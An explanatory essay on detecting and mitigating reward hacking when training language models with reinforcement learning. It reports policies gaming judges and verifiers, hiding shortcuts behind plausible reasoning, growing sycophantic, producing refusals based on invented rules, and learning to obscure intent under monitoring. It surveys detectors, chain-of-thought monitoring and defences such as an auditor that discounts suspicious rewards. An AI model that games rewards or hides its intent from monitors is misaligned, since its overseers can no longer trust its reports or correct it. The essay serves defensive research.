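The most useful thing to log is a second measurement of the policy's performance that doesn't feed into the reward. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics, using a fixed discriminative verifier that was given the reference answers. Around step 120, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0, which would have looked like a large improvement on its own. At the same time, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 58 percent to below 52 percent.

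Reward and true performance don't always diverge so suddenly. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared three kinds of exploit. When policies learned to agree with the user, reward and true performance rose together for a long time before diverging. When policies learned to write long answers, true performance peaked early and then declined. When policies could see the tests for a program, they soon learned to game the tests, and true performance dropped below its starting level. Because divergence can begin early or late, checks have to continue for the whole run.

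A gold judge can provide the second measurement at every checkpoint, but it may share the training judge's weaknesses, as it did in Liu's experiments with reasoning judges. A program that compares strings or runs tests has different weaknesses and needs very little computation.

People can also read a sample of the accepted answers. If a fraction s of accepted answers are exploits, a reader who checks n answers finds at least one exploit with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If 20 percent are exploits, reading 20 answers gives a 99 percent chance of finding one. If 5 percent are exploits, a reader needs about 60 answers for a 95 percent chance. The sample should include accepted answers to questions that the policy used to fail, because false positives on hard questions affect training most.

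Answer length and KL divergence are easy to log, but they show only that the policy has changed. Hacking can make answers either shorter or longer. In the experiments on hidden shortcuts described below, reasoning length and KL divergence changed in similar ways whether or not the policy was hacking. A sudden change in either is still a good reason to read some answers.

### A jump from 5 to 95 percent

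*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes an exploit that a research team found by accident. The team trained four models on each of four reward mixtures, for a total of 16 GRPO runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct.

Little changed for about 400 steps. Then the policy's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the team had kept out of training, rose from about 5 to 95 percent within a few hundred steps. Its HotpotQA score rose from about 30 to 95 percent. The team became suspicious because none of the other runs behaved like this.

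They checked whether each answer contained the reference answer or its main words. The table gives their results at the end of training, on 150 questions from each set. By then the judged score on SimpleQA had fallen to 31.3 percent, and Su does not explain why.

| Policy | Questions | Accepted by GPT-4o | Contained the reference | Accepted answers without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 8.0% | 12% |
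| Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 6.7% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 16.0% | About 74% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |

Su's summary states that only 6.7 percent of the answers marked correct contained the reference, but according to the table that figure is the share of all answers. GPT-4o accepted 47 of the 150 SimpleQA answers, and about 7 of those contained the reference.

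The word check is crude because it can miss a correct answer phrased differently, or count a response that mentions the reference but gives a different final answer. Still, it roughly agreed with GPT-4o before training, so the large gap afterward was a clear warning. Running it at every checkpoint would probably have exposed the problem soon after step 400.

The more familiar checks of testing on new questions and repeating the judgments would both have missed it. The same judge graded the new questions. Over five repeats on the same SimpleQA answers, GPT-4o's acceptance rate averaged 33.1 percent with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so it kept making the same mistakes.

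The policy had learned to answer with headings, bullet points and bold text. In the HotpotQA test, 59 percent of its answers contained headings, compared with at most 22 percent in any other run, and 55 percent contained a made-up section called "Key context".

To test whether the style caused the high scores, the team asked GPT-4o to reformat answers without changing their content. This raised the untrained model's SimpleQA score from 5.3 to 17.3 percent. A stronger reformatting model raised it to 20.0 percent but barely changed the hacking policy's score. This suggests GPT-4o gives structured answers higher scores. However, a reformatting model could also have corrected some facts, and Su does not report repeating the reference check on the reformatted answers. Even the reformatted answers scored well below the hacking policy's 31.3 percent, so the invented context probably mattered too.

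One run is enough to prove that a judge given the reference answer can reward wrong answers, and that a test on new questions can miss this. But one run can't show how common the problem is. Twelve of the 16 runs used this judge for at least part of the reward, and one of those 12 went wrong.

The evidence also doesn't show that the team's remedy worked. The team replaced the long grading prompt with five lines asking whether the two answers mean the same, and has seen no hacking since. But if one run in 12 would go wrong even with the new prompt, 12 more runs would all look normal about 35 percent of the time, and Su doesn't give the number of later runs. The team also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so an exploit that works on it could go unnoticed.

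### When the reasoning hides the shortcut

Su's team could see the exploit in the answers, but a policy can also take a shortcut and then write reasoning that looks like a real solution. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* by building training tasks with known loopholes.

In one version of the mathematics task, the correct answer appeared at the start of the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The policies learned to use both loopholes without mentioning them. One policy wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 equals 48. The product is 96, but the problem number gave the answer as 48. Another policy calculated 115,200 and then answered −115,200.

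The researchers' detection method, TRACE, assumes that a shortcut takes less work than solving the problem:

1. Cut off the policy's written reasoning at several points, such as after 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of its length.
2. At each point, make the policy answer immediately. In mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers.
3. Score these answers with the training reward and average them.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning used, and calculate the area under the curve.

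Suppose an honest solver's average rewards after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its reasoning are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. The mean, which approximates the area under the reward curve, is 0.32. A policy that copies the problem number might get 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for a mean of 0.96. TRACE flags an answer if its score is above the starting model's average. It doesn't need a reliable reward, because it measures how early the policy can earn the reward used in training, even a flawed one.

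The researchers compared TRACE with Qwen models prompted to read the reasoning and look for hacking. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks flagged. In one test with a 3-billion-parameter policy and leaked answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored less than 0.1. When only part of the mathematics training data had a loophole, which is more realistic, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

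Wang, Joshi and colleagues give no separate false alarm rate, but they describe likely causes of false alarms. A policy may raise its score without using a loophole if it keeps writing after it already knows the answer, or if it guesses the answer to a multiple-choice question. A policy that has really improved at a type of problem might also know the answer earlier, so the starting model's average could become too strict a threshold. The researchers suggest recalibrating on questions known to have no loophole.

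TRACE can also miss hacks. If the starting model already uses the loophole, the threshold will be too high. And if a policy stops writing reasoning, as one did in the programming task, TRACE has no reasoning to truncate.

The method also helped the researchers find a loophole. They divided answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare them, and the model correctly identified the problem numbers as the loophole. But their prompt had already said that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so the discovery was hardly independent.

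None of these loopholes involved a language model as judge. TRACE should work well on an exploit like Zhao's, where the judge accepts an opening phrase, as long as the policy still writes some reasoning. It would probably be less useful for Su's, because a policy either remembers a fact or doesn't, so even one that isn't exploiting the judge may be able to answer before it has reasoned much. Using TRACE with a judge also takes a lot of computation, since five answers at each of ten cutting points would require 50 extra verdicts for every answer tested.

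### Monitoring internal activations

A detector can also read the policy's activations, the internal numbers a model calculates as it produces each token. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) took three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained one version of each on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activations down into a smaller number of active features, then trained simple classifiers to tell from those features which version had produced a token. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over the answer and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

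The monitor was then tested on model versions that its classifiers had not seen, whose training data contained 5 to 90 percent reward-hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's labels, its F1 was between 0.76 and 0.95 on these versions and between 0.78 and 0.96 on those trained only on hacking examples. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so a monitor that reads only the beginning or the end could miss it.

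These results are promising but hard to apply to a training run. The models learned from prepared examples instead of discovering an exploit through a reward. The classifiers learned to identify which training data a model had received, which isn't quite the same as identifying whether a particular answer is a hack. The labels came from GPT-4o, which Su's policy fooled. The reported F1 is also perfect for the versions trained without hacking examples, where there should be few or no hacks to find, so it isn't clear what F1 measures there.

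A developer would also need examples of an exploit before it appears, or a detector that transfers to new exploits. Beigi and colleagues tested transfer with a different detector, which reads the reward model's activations instead of the policy's. Transfer between flattery and excessive length gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Transfer involving programs that game their tests gave only 0.55 to 0.62.

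OpenAI already uses activation classifiers alongside monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI halts the process. Its monitoring covers safety violations in general, so this is only weak evidence of how well such classifiers detect reward hacking.

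### Whether the judge should see the reasoning

Many reasoning models write private reasoning before their answer, and reading it can be very effective for finding reward hacking. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to monitor one of OpenAI's most advanced models as it trained on programming tasks. The monitor detected hacking much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

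If a trainer adds the monitor's verdict to the reward, so that the policy loses reward when it plans a hack, the policy can learn to keep hacking and hide its intent, which makes its reasoning less revealing. Baker's team found this under strong optimisation, according to Wang, Joshi and colleagues, who expect the same if a trainer penalises high TRACE scores but haven't tested it.

An ordinary judge can have this effect unintentionally if it reads the reasoning and lowers the score because of something it finds there. The main argument against letting the judge grade the reasoning comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which says that reasoning may contain information that a model's outputs are rewarded for not showing, such as an intention to misbehave. If the judge also grades the reasoning, the policy has an incentive to leave that information out of the reasoning too.

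Developers have accidentally exposed models' reasoning to graders in large training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, automated graders could read the policy's reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8 percent of its models' reasoning to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

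OpenAI found no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and its measure of how informative the reasoning was stayed fairly constant. The Redwood Research reviewer mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely, but pointed out that these tests could miss a rare effect. If the policy mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1 percent of the affected samples, and the grader penalised it only in those cases, the penalty would apply to about 15 in every million samples. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The policy could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its reasoning otherwise stayed the same.

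A judge that sees only the final answer, without the reasoning, can't catch unsound solutions like those in Mang's study. But a developer can ask the policy to include a full solution in its answer, as DeepSeek did with proofs, and have the judge grade that solution. The judge still doesn't grade the private reasoning, which a separate monitor can read.

This is the better arrangement on the available evidence, but it gives no guarantee. A policy could still write a sound solution after finding the answer by a shortcut. Redwood Research also notes that training on outputs alone can change the reasoning. However, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning at the scale of its leading models did not appear to make their reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor.

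When the monitor detects a hack, the developer should fix the flaw in the reward that the hack exploited instead of penalising the model for thinking about it. Even then, a developer who keeps discarding runs until the monitor stops raising alerts might select a policy that hides its exploits.

### Comparing the responses

Beigi and colleagues compared several defences on the same three tasks. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with length in tokens. Sycophancy is how readily the policy gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed.

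| Defence | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length | Programs that gamed their tests | Programs that passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| None | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained once | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
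| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty prevented about 40 percent of the rise in sycophancy but also about a quarter of the gain in helpfulness, as one would expect from a penalty on all change, good or bad. It did not prevent hacking in Liu's experiments.

Averaging several reward models prevented about half of the rise in sycophancy and a third of the rise in test gaming. Averaging works when the models make different mistakes, but models trained on the same data tend to make the same ones. The averaged models were scalar reward models, but the generative proof judges described earlier also shared many mistakes.

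Retraining the reward model on exploits worked better. To find exploits, Beigi and colleagues trained a policy called the Hacker to score highly with a fixed reward model. A small network called the Auditor learned to recognise the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's activations. The Hacker also earned reward for escaping detection, so each improved in response to the other. The second-to-last row of the table shows the result of retraining the reward model once on the Hacker's answers.

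Their full method leaves the reward model alone and uses the Auditor to reduce suspicious rewards:

R_gated = R × A^γ

Here R is the original reward, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ is 2 or 3. A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. When γ is 2, an answer with an A of 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward, and one with an A of 0.21 keeps about 4 percent.

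This was the best defence in the comparison for all three models tested. However, the researchers trained and tested the Auditor on the same three kinds of exploit, and its weak transfer to test gaming suggests that it could miss a new kind. The Auditor also stays fixed while the final policy trains, so the policy might learn to exploit its weaknesses too during a long run. The Auditor requires access to the reward model's activations, which a developer who rents a judge through an API won't have.

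Hong and colleagues instead updated their verifier at every step of the run. For each question, they took an answer from the current policy that a rule had accepted. In their tests, 96 percent of the answers accepted by the rule were correct, though it recognised only 63 percent of correct answers. An assistant model then rewrote the solution so that it ended in a wrong answer. The verifier learned to score the first above the second, using the Bradley–Terry model. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

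| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Fixed verifier | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Rules | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Verifier updated during the run | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The updates prevented the collapse, but the verifier's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed within half a point of 89.7 percent throughout the run, close to the fixed verifier's 89.4 percent. An offline test would therefore have shown almost no difference between the verifier that ruined the policy and the one that improved it.

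It is less clear why the updates worked. The wrong examples came from the assistant model, not from exploits the policy had found, so the verifier may never have trained on the answers that fooled its fixed version. Changing the verifier often may by itself have kept the policy from settling on one exploit. The researchers also skipped questions for which they had no correct answer to use, where false positives are most harmful. Retraining on the policy's own newest failures, as DeepSeek did with proofs, addresses this more directly but requires someone or something to label them.

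Rules alone scored within about half a point of the updated verifier and needed no second model. When a reasonable rule exists, the simplest response to exploitation is to return to it.

Stopping early also looks better than the table suggests. The table's scores for the fixed verifier were measured after the collapse. Before step 120, the Qwen policy trained with that verifier had reached about 58 percent on MATH500, almost the same as the final 58.05 percent with the updated verifier. A developer tracking accuracy could have kept that checkpoint. Knowing when to stop is much harder on tasks without a trustworthy measure of accuracy.

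Once the reward is repaired, resuming from a checkpoint saved before the hacking began seems safer. Beigi and colleagues found that training a policy to game programming tests also raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although nothing had rewarded sycophancy. They deliberately trained this policy to exploit and evade, so an ordinary policy may show a weaker effect.

### An order of checks

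A developer can work through these checks in roughly this order, starting with the easiest:

1. **Watch for sudden changes in reward and answer length at every step.** Zhao's policy shrank its answers to fewer than 30 tokens, and Su's policy suddenly improved after 400 steps.
2. **Compare the judge's verdicts with a string match, a rule or a set of tests at every checkpoint.** A string match exposed the wrong answers that GPT-4o had accepted in Su's run, and benchmark accuracy exposed the failure of Hong's fixed verifier.
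3. **Score a sample with a different judge, using different instructions.** GPT-4o caught the policy that answered with an opening brace. Mahmoud's panel preferred the original medical answers once it no longer had the rubrics.
4. **Read some of the highest-scoring answers.** This revealed the refusals based on invented rules, which both the training judge and the gold judge had approved.
5. **Cut the reasoning short if the answers still look sound.** This caught the policies that copied the problem number or added a minus sign.
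6. **Repeat the checks until the run ends.** The planted self-praise exploit was still absent at step 300 and had taken hold by step 500.
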